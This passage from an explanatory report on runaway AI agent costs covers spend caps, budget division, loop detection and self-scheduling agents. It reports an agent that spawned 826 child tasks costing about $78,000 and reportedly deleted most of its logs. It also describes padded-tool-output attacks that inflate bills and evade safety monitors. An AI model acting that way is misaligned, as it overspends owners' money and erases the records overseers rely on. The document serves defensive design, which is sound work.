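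Google Cloud (2026) released a preview of spend cap budgets on July 27. Each budget covers one service in one project for a calendar month, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. The eligible services are Gemini, Cloud Run, and Google's agent platform and cloud functions. IT Brief UK reports that Google intends the caps to act within minutes for AI services, and that reaching a cap doesn't delete any data. In the preview, the block imposed by a cap stayed in place until someone lifted it manually. The later general release added monthly resets.

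Khan describes AWS budget actions that automatically cut off services when an account's spending passes a threshold, and limits on a single session with Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. Khan doesn't say how quickly either takes effect. AWS added monthly project limits later.

Each of these caps covers only its own provider's charges. If the accounting agent spent most of its money on services other than the model, a cap on model spending would have saved little. Such a cap also wouldn't have stopped the agent that scanned DN42 from renting machines.

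### The wallet that refilled itself

Prepayment can also work as a hard cap, because the provider can refuse calls when the balance reaches zero. Jenkins, the Maxio chief executive whose agent wasted $1,000 in a weekend, had a prepaid token balance. But Lichtenberg reports that Jenkins had set it to refill automatically by $1,000 from a card whenever it ran out, so it did not cap total spending.

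Many of Maxio's employees had spending limits and needed approval to exceed them. Jenkins had exempted himself, and noticed the charge only after checking a usage dashboard at dinner. Limiting the number of refills would have made the wallet cap spending again. With one refill a month, for example, Jenkins could have spent at most the opening balance plus $1,000.

A cap can also fail because of how software enforces it by default. The Claude apps gateway, which a company can place between its developers and the models, can limit each developer's spending by day, week or month. It checks the developer's total before each request and adds the cost after each response, so a developer with 20 agents working at once could exceed the limit by the cost of up to 20 calls.

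Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* explains that if the gateway can't reach the database of spending totals within two seconds, it lets the request through. This keeps a database failure from stopping every developer's work, but it also lets a runaway agent spend without a cap while the database is down. A company that prefers an interruption to unmetered spending can set the gateway to block these requests instead.

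Owners can also misread what a cap covers. If a company gives its contractors a group cap of $100 a day, the gateway applies it to each person, so thirty contractors can spend $3,000 a day in total. A similar mistake can be worse with agents, because an agent may be able to add members to the group by itself.

### Dividing $10 among four agents

Suppose an agent has a budget of $10. It spends $2, starts four child agents and tells each of them to stay within the remaining $8. Every child can obey this instruction, and the total can still reach

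$2 + 4 × $8 = $34

If each child passes its whole $8 budget to each of its own four children, the total can reach $130. The parent should divide its budget among its children instead of giving each one the full amount.

The usual rule is that the children's budgets must add up to no more than what the parent has left. If the parent keeps $1 for its own remaining work, each child gets $7 ÷ 4 = $1.75. A child that wants four helpers has to pay for them out of its $1.75, which comes to less than 44 cents each. However many generations follow, the total stays within $10, provided no agent overspends its share. This solves the problem of breadth that depth limits leave open: if every run costs at least ten cents, $10 can't pay for more than 100 runs, in whatever shape the tree grows. (For agents that schedule later runs, the budget also has to outlive the run that created it.)

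*Bounded Agents* (2026), a security design for agents that delegate, requires limits to fall or stay the same at each handover. The surrounding system tracks the limits so that an agent can't raise its own. Lowering each agent's limit doesn't cap total spending, because four child agents with $7 each are all below their parent's $8 limit but could spend $28 together.

The software library in *Concordat* (2026) subtracts each child's allowance from the parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $10 could "give" a child minus $5 and end up with $15. The next version fixed this.

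Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, call the rule a conservation law and suggest keeping 10–15% of the budget in reserve. They let agents that finish early return unused budget to a common pool for others to use. In their test, three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a report writer) worked through 50 topics, with 100,000 tokens for each topic. Their combined shares never exceeded the total.

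That result isn't surprising, since the software enforced the rule when it handed out the shares. But in one trial, even though the shares were correct, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000, or 40% too many, by the time the software stopped it. Ye and Tan explain that a program learns how many tokens a call used only after the call ends, so their system can stop the next call but not a large one already in progress. A system that divides the budget also needs to reserve part of it before each call. In one of Khan's later tests, Agent Contracts refused calls in advance based on their estimated cost and stayed within the budget.

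### Khan's test of three agents at once

Child agents can also share one budget without dividing it, but then timing matters. Khan gave three agents a common budget of 60 thousandths of a cent. Each was to make one model call costing 23 thousandths, so the three calls together would cost 69 thousandths, which is more than the budget.

| How the agents shared the money | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent | Trials over budget |
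| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| One counter, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares, enforced ownership | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares, enforced ownership | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The unlocked counter failed because all three agents checked it before any of them had recorded a cost, the same race that Khan found in the bug reports. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, points out that a check can reject a call that is too expensive, but only reserving the money stops another agent from spending it.

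A lock lets only one agent at a time read and change the counter. With the lock in place, the first agent reserved 31 thousandths, a cautious estimate for a call that cost 23. That left only 29, so the program refused the next agent's call.

Enforced ownership relies on Rust, a programming language in which a value can have a single owner. Code that copies a budget, or spends it after giving it away, doesn't compile, so neither mistake can reach a running system. Khan translated the unlocked version into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three.

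Khan used settings that make a model's replies nearly identical each time, so the 30 trials are closer to one demonstration repeated 30 times than to 30 independent tests. But the race doesn't depend on chance, only on whether the calls together cost more than the budget. In a separate test with more varied replies, Khan's method never exceeded a cap or wrongly refused a call in 160 runs.

A programmer can enforce a budget without Rust. The locked counter also stayed within the budget, and for a single agent, four lines of Python with the same cost estimates did as well as Khan's library. Enforced ownership has the advantage of still working when the programmer forgets the lock.

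### Refunds that come too early

A reservation can fail if the program releases it before the outcome of the call is certain. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget for two payments and two workers, A and B, who may make one payment each:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
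3. The system waits, decides that A has failed and returns A's money to the budget.
4. B uses the returned money for another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The system has now made three payments with money for two, although every step looked reasonable. Zhu and Wang propose keeping the money reserved until the receiving service confirms that the payment didn't happen. If nobody can find out whether it did, the money stays reserved permanently. *Agent libOS* similarly charges the full reserved amount when an outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists.

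Model calls can create the same problem. If a program stops waiting after 60 seconds, the provider may still finish the reply and charge for it. A program that adds the cost of every timed-out call back to its budget and tries again could overspend while its own records show money left.

### The price of reserving too much

Khan's default method typically reserves four to six times what a call actually costs. It estimates input tokens from the length of the text, adds a safety margin, and assumes the reply will be as long as the program allows.

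An agent that makes one call at a time gets the excess reservation back after each call, so reserving too much limits it mainly when the budget is nearly gone. The limit is tighter when many agents work at once. If a call costs 50 cents and the program reserves $2.50 for it, a $10 budget allows four simultaneous calls instead of 20. In the test with three agents, dividing the budget of 60 gave each agent 20, less than the 31 it needed to reserve, so none could start, even though the full budget would have covered two calls.

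Khan also tried the method in Rig, a toolkit for building agents in Rust, with a workload of 40 small tasks and a cap of five cents. The program completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks at the average price. Losing those tasks seems a modest drawback for a cap that holds, although an owner with a small budget might disagree.

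A program can reserve budget more accurately by counting the tokens exactly before each call. This brought reservations to within about 10% of the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds per call. That delay would be annoying in a chat window but probably wouldn't matter for an agent that works overnight.

Reasoning models are harder to budget for because the provider also charges for the hidden text they produce while working out an answer. Khan reports that this text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible reply, and that the usual limit on reply length doesn't always cover it. When it doesn't, a reservation based on the visible reply can be far too low. An 8,000-token reply from Opus 5.5 costs 16 cents, but hidden reasoning ten times as long would add $1.60. Khan recommends using the provider's own setting for the amount of reasoning as the main limit, and adding an allowance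 for reasoning to every reservation. This makes reservations even more conservative, and Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

Even a good estimate depends on the provider reporting usage accurately, because the program uses that report to decide how much unused money to return. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the true usage, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget, with an average overrun of 14% across all the sessions. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session went over budget. Khan cites four bug reports about missing or incorrect usage figures in one popular toolkit, so the problem isn't purely hypothetical. Comparing the records with the actual bill every few calls reduced the overruns considerably, but that works only if billing data arrives promptly, and the Firebase team's was hours late.

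### When a cap stops useful work

A spending cap can stop an agent in the middle of a task. Suppose an agent reaches its cap halfway through moving customer records to a new database. Some records are now in the new database and others are still in the old one, and the agent can't pay for the call that would fix this.

A cap can also stop work unrelated to the runaway. If a test agent uses up an organization's monthly limit on the 3rd, the customer service agent also stops for four weeks unless someone raises the limit. OpenAI warns that hard limits can interrupt live services. For a shop that takes orders through an agent, a day's outage could easily cost more than a typical runaway.

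Caps can also block a project too early. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini customer reports that Google blocked a project for 15 hours after only ¥9,089 in recorded spending. This is a single report, and another limit may have caused the block.

Separate accounts largely protect unrelated work. Anthropic lets an organization have up to 1,000 workspaces, each with its own keys and monthly spending limit, so a test agent with a $50 limit can't use up the customer service budget. However, Anthropic's *Workspaces* warns that a limit on the default workspace may not count or stop some usage, including sessions of Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service. To cap those sessions, an owner can run them in a separate workspace or rely on the organization's limit, which does cover them.

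To avoid leaving work half-finished, the owner can set limits in stages. Google sends emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of a spend cap, and Claude Code sends warnings at 75% and 95% to developers who use the gateway. An email helps only if someone reads it in time, so it makes sense to attach an automatic action to each stage. At 80%, for example, the program could stop accepting new tasks but finish the ones in progress, and a person could approve more money. The hard stop would still apply at 100%.

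The program can also hold back enough money for an orderly shutdown. If the agent moving customer records has a $10 budget, it might have to stop ordinary work at $9 and use the last dollar to finish the current record, save its position and write a note for whoever continues. The reserve has to grow as the conversation gets longer, because each shutdown call resends the conversation. Once the conversation reaches 108,000 tokens, a dollar pays for only two such calls at Opus 5.5's uncached price.

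Ideally an agent would predict well before then that its money will run out. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to estimate at each step how much more of their budget they would need, and to raise an alarm if they were unlikely to finish. The more capable agents weren't reliably better at this; the correlation between general ability and budget awareness was only about 0.35. Training improved the skill, so future agents may do better. For now, the program should trigger the shutdown at a fixed amount and treat the agent's own forecast as an extra warning.

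Ye and Tan's experiments give some idea of how much useful work a limit can prevent. One agent wrote code for 70 programming problems while another tested it and sent it back for revision. With a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, the pair used 90% fewer tokens on average than with no budget and up to six rounds. They solved 37 problems instead of 42. That difference isn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of that size.

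The budget probably doesn't account for all of the savings. The number of model calls only halved, so each call must also have used far fewer tokens. Ye and Tan told the agents with limits how much they had left, which may have encouraged shorter replies.

A hard cap can also be well above normal spending. If an agent usually costs $20 a day, a daily cap of $200 leaves plenty of room for a busy day. At the accounting agent's rate, that cap would have stopped the spending after about 15 seconds. The two agents that asked each other for clarification would have cost at most about $2,200 over their 11 days, instead of $47,000.

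Most of the providers' caps are monthly. The equivalent monthly cap of $6,000 is much less protective than a daily one, because the accounting agent could have spent all of it in under eight minutes. An owner who wants a daily cap may have to enforce it with a gateway or in the agent's own program. Even with a daily cap, a useless loop that costs $10 a day could run for years without reaching the limit.

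## Telling a runaway from useful repetition

To catch a loop too cheap to reach its cap, an owner has to look for other signs of trouble. Repetition alone doesn't prove that something is wrong, because useful programs also repeat steps. They poll (check repeatedly whether something has finished), retry after failures, and read long lists one page at a time, as the paging job that Lambda stopped was doing.

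### Three agents that repeat themselves

Consider three cases:

- An agent checks every ten minutes whether a slow software build has finished.
- An agent searches a company's files for a contract that isn't there, and rewords the query after each failure.
- Two agents politely ask each other for clarification, like the pair that kept going for 11 days.

Most people would call the first case useful and the other two runaways, at least after they had gone on for a while. The table shows how four possible definitions of a runaway classify all three cases.

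| Definition of a runaway | Slow build | Reworded search | Two polite agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same input again | False alarm | Missed | Missed |
| No change in state | False alarm if the status stays the same | Caught if only the results count | Missed if messages count |
| No progress toward the goal | Unclear | Caught after a few tries | Caught if someone defines progress |
| Cost above value | Correct | Correct | Correct |

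The first definition misclassifies all three agents. The build watcher sends exactly the same request every time, while the other two may never repeat themselves word for word.

The second depends on what counts as state. A build server may return "still running" for three hours while the build progresses normally. If it also reports the elapsed time, every response is different, even when the build has frozen. The searching agent keeps getting empty results, but its conversation grows with each attempt.

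Progress is closer to what the owner cares about, but it's hard to measure. The build watcher makes no progress of its own because it can only wait. The first few rewordings of a search are worthwhile because people do file contracts under odd names. Anyone who read a single exchange between the two polite agents would probably think they were making progress.

Comparing cost with value gives the right answer in all three cases, but nobody has the numbers it needs. Suppose finding the contract is worth $20 and each search costs 10 cents. Another search is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1 in 200, but nobody knows whether the twentieth rewording of the search has that chance.

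Whether repetition is useful can also change without any visible sign. If the build watcher's conversation is 50,000 tokens long, each check costs 20 cents at Opus 5.5's uncached input price, or $1.20 an hour. That is cheap if a developer is waiting for the build, but the same checks with the same answers are worthless if the build server has frozen and will report "still running" forever.

A runaway costs more than it is worth, and nothing effective stops it. An agent that makes five hopeless searches and gives up has wasted 50 cents, but it isn't a runaway, because it stopped. Hou and colleagues searched only for the lack of an effective stop, and left out agents that make no progress in ways the code doesn't reveal.

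### Why no general test exists

It would be convenient to have a program that could read any other program and tell whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write one. The argument is short:

1. Suppose such a checker exists and is always right.
2. Write a second program that takes the text of any program and asks the checker whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
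3. Make the second program do the opposite. If the answer is "it stops", it runs forever, and if the answer is "it runs forever", it stops.
4. Give the second program its own text. Whatever the checker answers about it is wrong, so the checker can't exist.

The proof rules out a test that works for every program, but it's still possible to show that a particular program stops, such as one that counts to ten. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) explains that existing tools approximate an answer and sometimes can't reach one. It reports that language models often judge correctly whether a program stops but frequently fail to prove it formally, so their judgment could serve as a warning but not as a guarantee.

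An agent with an enforced limit of 50 calls will stop after at most 50 calls, so its owner can work out the highest possible cost beforehand. *SoK* (2025), a paper on agent security, goes too far in arguing that predicting an agent's final state is equivalent to Turing's problem, so nobody can quantify the risk in advance. The build watcher is also hard to predict for a more ordinary reason than Turing's. Whether it stops depends on what a build server does tomorrow, which isn't in the agent's code.

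The owner wants to know whether an agent's work is useful, not just whether the agent will stop. An agent may run a million useless searches before it stops, whereas one that writes a useful report every morning may never need to stop. A limit guarantees an end but doesn't detect whether the work is still useful before then, so developers also check for signs of trouble that might justify stopping earlier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends a maximum number of steps along with checks for repeated calls and for a lack of change in the agent's state.

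### Repeated calls

The simplest sign of a runaway is an agent repeating the same tool call with the same inputs. The test system in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts consecutive identical calls. After five, it adds a reminder to the conversation. If the calls are also failing in the same way, it ends the run after eight.

This rule works fairly well for the build watcher. The reminder arrives at the fifth check, 40 minutes in, but the run continues because the checks aren't failing. If the agent calls a timer between checks, the reminder never arrives, because each timer call breaks the streak. For the same reason, the rule would miss a harmful loop that alternates between two calls.

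The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) instead checks a window of its 20 most recent calls. It compares short fingerprints computed from each call's tool name and inputs, so other calls in between don't hide a repeat. The developers added this check after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. The check catches such loops within three repetitions, much sooner than their earlier step limits. But it could also flag the build watcher after only 20 minutes.

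Both rules ignore calls with different inputs. This is correct for a job that reads pages 1, 2 and 3 in turn, but it also means that a failing search counts as a new call if one word changes.

Exact repetition is still common enough to be worth checking for. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) looked for agents that made the same call at least three turns in a row, and found this in 12.4% of one model's samples and 28.9% of another's. It also describes an agent that reused a failed plan, which a count of identical calls could miss. One of its examples of repetition is an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, which would have been useful if each command moved the agent one square across a map.

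### Repeated calls with unchanged results

A detector can avoid some of these false alarms by also comparing the results. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a loop only if the agent repeats an earlier call and gets exactly the same result. In one example, an agent has to count groups of online servers on a grid. It finds an unvisited server but forgets to mark it as visited, so its next search returns the same server.

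Under this definition, three moves north don't form a loop if the agent sees a new place each time, but two identical "still running" messages do. The definition also misses loops whose results contain a changing detail, such as the time.

Chen and colleagues found that looping runs failed more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the others. Some of this difference may arise because hard tasks cause both loops and failures. But 52% of its looping runs succeeded, so even a definite loop doesn't prove that a run will fail.

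Loops also became more common when the program shortened the agent's history to save space. A small model, Qwen3-8B, looped in 29% of tasks with its full history and 57% with summaries. To find out why, the researchers copied the history at 300 points in its runs and removed the record of the latest call from one copy of each. The model immediately repeated that call in 49% of samples without the record and 3% with it. Summarizing a long history makes each request to the model cheaper, but repeated work may cancel some of the savings.

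Blocking repeated calls did little to change the model's behaviour. When the program returned the earlier result instead of running the call again, Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeat in 71% of tasks, about as often as before. It worked better to train the model on its own loops, teaching it to prefer the step that had eventually got it out. The share of tasks with loops fell from 57% to 6% and the average number of steps from 15 to fewer than 5, while the success rate stayed at about 25%, so most of the extra steps on these tasks had achieved nothing.

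### Combining signs, and what to do with an alarm

To catch the reworded search, a detector has to compare meanings. George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, tried this on 1,575 runs of a stock market application. One method looked for repeated patterns in the sequence of calls, and another looked for text with similar meaning. They scored each with F1, which combines two measures:

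F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of real loops that the detector found. The F1 score combines them, and a perfect detector scores 1. The pattern method scored 0.08 and the meaning method 0.28, but the two methods combined scored 0.72, with a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.86.

The combined detector found 86% of the loops, but 38% of its alarms were false. In a system where loops are rarer, a larger share of the alarms would probably be false. If every alarm ended a run, the owner could lose a lot of good work.

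A false alarm does much less harm if the program only sends the agent a reminder. *RADAgent* (2026), a system that uses an open model to analyse DNA sequencing data, responds to repeated calls by sending the model an instruction to stop and summarize. It did this 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop in 12 cases. In the other two, the agent kept making calls until it reached its limit. Fourteen cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the two failures show why even a system with good reminders needs a hard limit.

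### A rule for growing inputs

A third sign is sudden growth in the amount of text the agent sends to the model. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule based on this sign to defend against attacks that run up a victim's bill. In these attacks, a tool the agent already has permission to use returns results padded with useless text. Every later call resends the padding, so the owner pays for it repeatedly. The title refers to any tool output that stays in the conversation and keeps adding to the bill.

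The rule stops the agent at call t if

Δp_t > τ_abs, or if both Δp_t / p_1 > θ_r and Δp_t > τ_min

The symbols have these meanings:

- p_t is the number of input tokens in call t, so p_1 is the size of the first call.
- Δp_t is the growth since the previous call, p_t − p_(t−1).
- τ_abs is the most that the input may grow in one step, whatever its original size.
- θ_r is the most that it may grow in one step as a multiple of the first call.
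- τ_min is a minimum growth, below which the program ignores the multiple. Without it, a run that began with a 50-token question could trip the rule by adding a paragraph.

Zhang and colleagues tested three settings:

| Setting | τ_abs (tokens) | θ_r | τ_min (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 5,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Moderate | 10,000 | 3 | 2,000 |
| Relaxed | 50,000 | 10 | 2,000 |

The agent in the earlier example, which starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per call, never trips the rule, even at the strict setting. At the moderate setting, it would have to add more than 10,000 tokens in one step, which could happen if it opened a long file. The multiple makes no difference here because three times the first call is 30,000 tokens, which is above the 10,000-token limit. At this setting, the multiple matters only for runs that start with fewer than about 3,300 tokens.

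The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks at each setting, and their defence stopped all 123 replays. The defence combined the growth rule with limits on total input size, tool calls and cost, but the growth rule contributed most. In a separate test with one attack of each of six types, removing the rule delayed the stop for five of them from the second or third call to the fourth, fifth or sixth. Those five attacks then cost 4 to 15 times as much before they were stopped.

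On ordinary work, the moderate rule raised two false alarms in 1,050 runs, both when the first input was unusually small. But the 1,050 runs averaged only about three calls each, and a coding agent that opens files for hours has many more chances to trigger the rule.

A fixed ceiling of 20,000 input tokens also stopped all six types of attack with no false alarms. But on average it acted after 26% of the attack's cost, compared with 5% for a slightly adjusted growth rule. It would also be useless for the agent in the example, which passes 20,000 tokens on its seventh call.

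The growth rule correctly does not flag the build watcher, since "still running" adds only a few tokens. But it would also miss the reworded search and the two polite agents, unless their messages were extraordinarily long. An attacker who knows the thresholds can also stay below them. When the researchers built such cases, the other three limits caught them.

### Correct answers at 658 times the cost

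An agent may be unhealthy even if it keeps finishing its tasks. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a malicious tool that draws an agent into a long series of calls, each with a lot of unnecessary text, and then gives it the correct result.

Mistral Large had the largest increase of the six models, from an average of 87 output tokens per query to 57,255, or 658 times as many. At Opus 5.5's output price, that would raise the cost per query from less than a fifth of a cent to $1.15. The smallest increase was about 65 times.

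Most of the answers were still right, so someone who checked only the final answer would usually have found nothing wrong. Mistral Large normally succeeded on 84% of these queries, and under attack it both produced the long chain and finished the task on 78%. The drop was larger for one other model, from 95% to 76%.

Asking a model to detect the attacks didn't help much either. Zhou and colleagues had the agent's own model consider whether to abort and two safety models review the whole exchange. Each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The safety models check for harmful content, and the extra calls looked like a tedious but legitimate procedure. Limits on tokens and calls reduced the cost, although the attack tended to use up whatever the limit allowed.

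These tests used simple tasks with a single tool, and agents in real use may behave differently. But the problem can occur without an attacker. DataChef's function triggered itself for two weeks while the system produced the right results. A correct final answer doesn't show how much an agent wasted in reaching it.

The cost of each finished task is more informative. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future defences compare an agent's behaviour with what is normal for it. A query that usually takes 87 tokens stands out when it takes 57,000. The comparison is harder for a coding agent, whose tasks might reasonably cost anywhere from ten cents to $50.

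Security guidance has also begun to focus more on costs. OWASP, a community that publishes lists of common software risks, ranks "unbounded consumption" sixth in its 2026 list for language model applications, up from tenth in 2025. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* described applications that let users run a model excessively and without controls. Its recommendations included limits on request rates and the number of queued actions.

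According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, the new entry focuses on the difference between an attack's cost to the attacker and its cost to the victim. Limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, because one request can cost hundreds of times as much as another. The entry calls for controls that count tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers that can halt individual agents. It is mainly about attackers, but these controls would work just as well against accidents. Three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote among practitioners and only a quarter from recorded incidents, so the higher rank doesn't mean that runaways have become more common.

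### Budgets that depend on progress

Fixed limits also stop agents that are doing well. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a limit of five rounds of tool calls in a row interrupted all 60 ordinary jobs, which took 8 to 12 steps each. They then changed the limit to take the growth of the conversation into account. The new version interrupted none of the 60, and the full set of limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks.

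They also tried raising the budget as the agent made progress. Each of 24 jobs had ten milestones, and the program around the agent checked each one, so the agent couldn't get more money just by reporting success. Every job started with 10 cents, which rose to 13 cents after seven milestones and 16 cents after all ten. The agent completed 22 of the 24 jobs this way, compared with 13 under a fixed cap of 10 cents, which cut off nine jobs early.

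Some of that improvement came from having more money. The researchers didn't test a fixed cap of 16 cents, which might have done as well but would have let a stuck agent spend 16 cents instead of 10. The order of the runs also seems to have mattered. With the fixed cap they did test, the agent completed 4 of 12 jobs when that version ran first and 9 of 12 when it ran second, perhaps because the provider had cached some of the text by then.

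This approach works best when a program can check the milestones. An agent that moves customer records could receive more money for every thousand records that arrive intact. For the two polite agents, a milestone might be a finished section of their market research, though its quality would be hard for a program to check. The build watcher has no milestones until the build ends, so a deadline suits it better. If builds normally take an hour, the agent could stop checking after three hours and ask a person to look at the server.

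## Which defences carry over to agents that create their own follow-up jobs

The build watcher can keep to a three-hour deadline because all its checks happen in one session. If each check were instead a separate run that read a short prompt, found the build unfinished and scheduled the next run before stopping, no run would reach a deadline measured from its own start, because each would last only a few seconds. Most of the defences described so far have a similar weakness. They either count something within one execution or need a record passed from each execution to the next, and a follow-up job can start with its count reset and no such record.

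### How an agent schedules its next run

In Claude Code, the model can schedule tasks with a tool named CronCreate. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, the model supplies a time and a prompt and chooses whether the task repeats. A one-time task deletes itself after it runs. A repeating task runs for the last time seven days after it was created, then deletes itself. A session can hold up to 50 tasks at once.

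The build watcher's self-paced loop uses another tool, ScheduleWakeup. After each check, the model either schedules the next one, between a minute and an hour ahead, or ends the loop. If it does neither, Claude Code wakes the model once more about 20 minutes later and ends the loop if the model still schedules nothing. This is a sensible default because the loop stops if the model fails to schedule another check.

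The seven-day expiry also applies to self-paced loops, but how much work a loop can do in that time depends on how often it runs. Hourly checks add up to 168 in a week, which would cost about $67 at 40 cents each. Checks a minute apart could reach 10,080 and cost about $4,000.

These tasks run only while Claude Code is open, although a user can move a session to the background and close the terminal. Anthropic also offers routines, which run in the cloud even when the user's computer is off. A routine can run at most once an hour, and each run starts from a fresh copy of the project's files.

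OpenClaw is an agent platform that people often leave running around the clock. By default, its heartbeat runs the agent every 30 minutes to look for anything that needs attention. OpenClaw also has separate scheduled jobs. According to its *Automation schedules*, a repeating job can propose when to run its next check, and OpenClaw adjusts that time to fit within bounds set for the job.

Events can wake the agent between heartbeats. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives a minimum of 30 seconds between these event turns, and a second guard delays further turns once five have started within 60 seconds. Both limits cover only events that the heartbeat system handles. OpenClaw now sends some other events, such as the end of a background command on the host machine, through its ordinary message queue.

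Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, is stricter. By default, a run started by its scheduler can't create, change or remove jobs. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* explains that this is meant to prevent runaway scheduling loops. The owner can lift the restriction with one setting. Docker's *Scheduler Tool* describes another agent that can schedule instructions for itself, so the ability is no longer unusual.

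*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study of OpenClaw agents, found that scheduled tasks frequently failed to run. Such failures give some accidental protection against runaway loops, but OpenClaw has since fixed dozens of scheduling bugs.

### Who set the schedule

Stories about scheduled agents wasting money are fairly easy to find, but in most of them a person or the software's built-in timer set the schedule.

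The best-known case is u/procrastinator_eng's post *I accidentally burned ~$6,000 of Claude usage overnight with one command*. The user told Claude Code to check some proposed code changes every 30 minutes and forgot about it. The loop ran 46 times in 26 hours and, together with a long analytics session, reportedly cost about $6,000. The user blames the cache, which kept the conversation for only about five minutes. Each check was therefore charged for storing the conversation again, which had grown to about 800,000 tokens.

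That explains only a small part of the bill. According to the post, storing text in the cache costs 12.5 times as much as reading it from there, which is 1.25 times the normal input price with Anthropic's standard discount for cached text. At Opus 5.5's input price, storing 800,000 tokens would cost $4, so 46 checks would cost at most $184 if each stored the conversation once. The user had an older model, Opus 4.7, but its price would have to be more than thirty times as high to account for the bill.

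A later edit to the post gives a more likely reason. The user had loops running in several sessions at once, on a local machine and on virtual machines. The "one command" in the title meant the loop command in general, not a single use of it. *One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight* retells the story with one loop and one other session. It estimates that a limit of ten checks would have kept the cost under $1,500, which assumes that this loop caused the whole bill.

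The heartbeat incident is much smaller and better documented. Suzuki Shoten's *OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong* describes an agent that spent $1.29 in just over two and a half hours one night in March 2026, when a whole day should have cost three cents. The file with its heartbeat instructions was empty, but the agent followed an instruction in another file to find tasks proactively. It also followed an instruction to check the size of its conversation after every reply, and each check made the conversation longer.

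At that rate, a full day would have cost about $12. The owner wrote the instructions, but OpenClaw's timer started the run. OpenClaw no longer reads the instruction file at run time, and its default prompt now tells the agent not to infer old tasks from earlier chats.

Two days later, Mojabi (2026), in *How a Silent Cron Loop Burned Through My Entire AI Token Budget*, reported losing a day's budget in 20 minutes to their own scheduled OpenClaw jobs. The jobs' settings wrongly pointed to the main chat session, which caused a model-switching error. OpenClaw's gateway then retried about 20 times, using more than 60,000 tokens each time. The repetition came from these retries rather than the schedule. The retries would cost about $5 in total at Opus 5.5's input price.

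In two other cases, agents did create the work. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that in the *Agents of Chaos* experiments an attacker could get an agent to set up a background polling job with no clear stopping condition. Someone other than the owner also trapped two agents in a circular exchange for at least nine days. That exchange used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost 24 cents at Opus 5.5's input price, while the 11-day conversation cost $47,000.

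According to *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026), a Codex user asked the agent to check a product's interface in July 2026, and it created 826 child tasks, including work on servers, logins and a software release. The user estimated the cost at $78,000, or about $94 per task.

One group of 104 tasks recorded 147.9 billion tokens. Even if that group accounted for the whole $78,000, the price was only 53 cents per million tokens, so most of the tokens must have come from a cache or been counted more than once. The agent reportedly deleted most of its logs, so there is little left to check. The tasks had no timers, so the repetition came from delegation.

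| Incident | Reported cost | Who or what set the schedule | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks of code changes | About $6,000 | The user | First-hand, but the explanation covers little of the bill |
| Night-time heartbeat | $1.29 | OpenClaw's built-in timer | First-hand, with session records |
| Model-switch retries | One day's token budget | The owner | First-hand, with approximate figures |
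| Background polling job | Unknown | The agent, at an attacker's request | Research experiment, described in a survey |
| 826 child tasks | $78,000 | The agent, without a timer | News report of an estimate, with most logs missing |

None of these is a clear case of an agent scheduling a job that then scheduled another, and so on, so for now, testing the defences against such a chain means comparing the documentation with some arithmetic.

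### Lineage across a timer

An AWS function can use the company's scheduling service, EventBridge Scheduler, to run itself again in an hour. AWS's library presumably attaches the usual lineage header to the request that creates the schedule. But that request only saves the schedule. An hour later, the scheduler sends the event that runs the function.

AWS doesn't list scheduled starts among the triggers that loop detection covers, and its other documents suggest that the count is lost while a job waits to start. EventBridge, the related event service, can pass on a trace header only if the program that published the event included one, and AWS says its tracing tool doesn't follow scheduled events.

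The scheduler can add information to the event. AWS's *Adding context attributes in EventBridge Scheduler* lists the schedule's identifier, the planned time, an execution ID and an attempt number. None of these identifies the run that created the schedule. The attempt number doesn't help either, because it counts attempts to deliver one event, much like a queue's receive count, and would start again with the next schedule.

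A developer could settle the question in about 20 minutes by writing a function that schedules itself to run again a minute later and checking whether it runs a seventeenth time.

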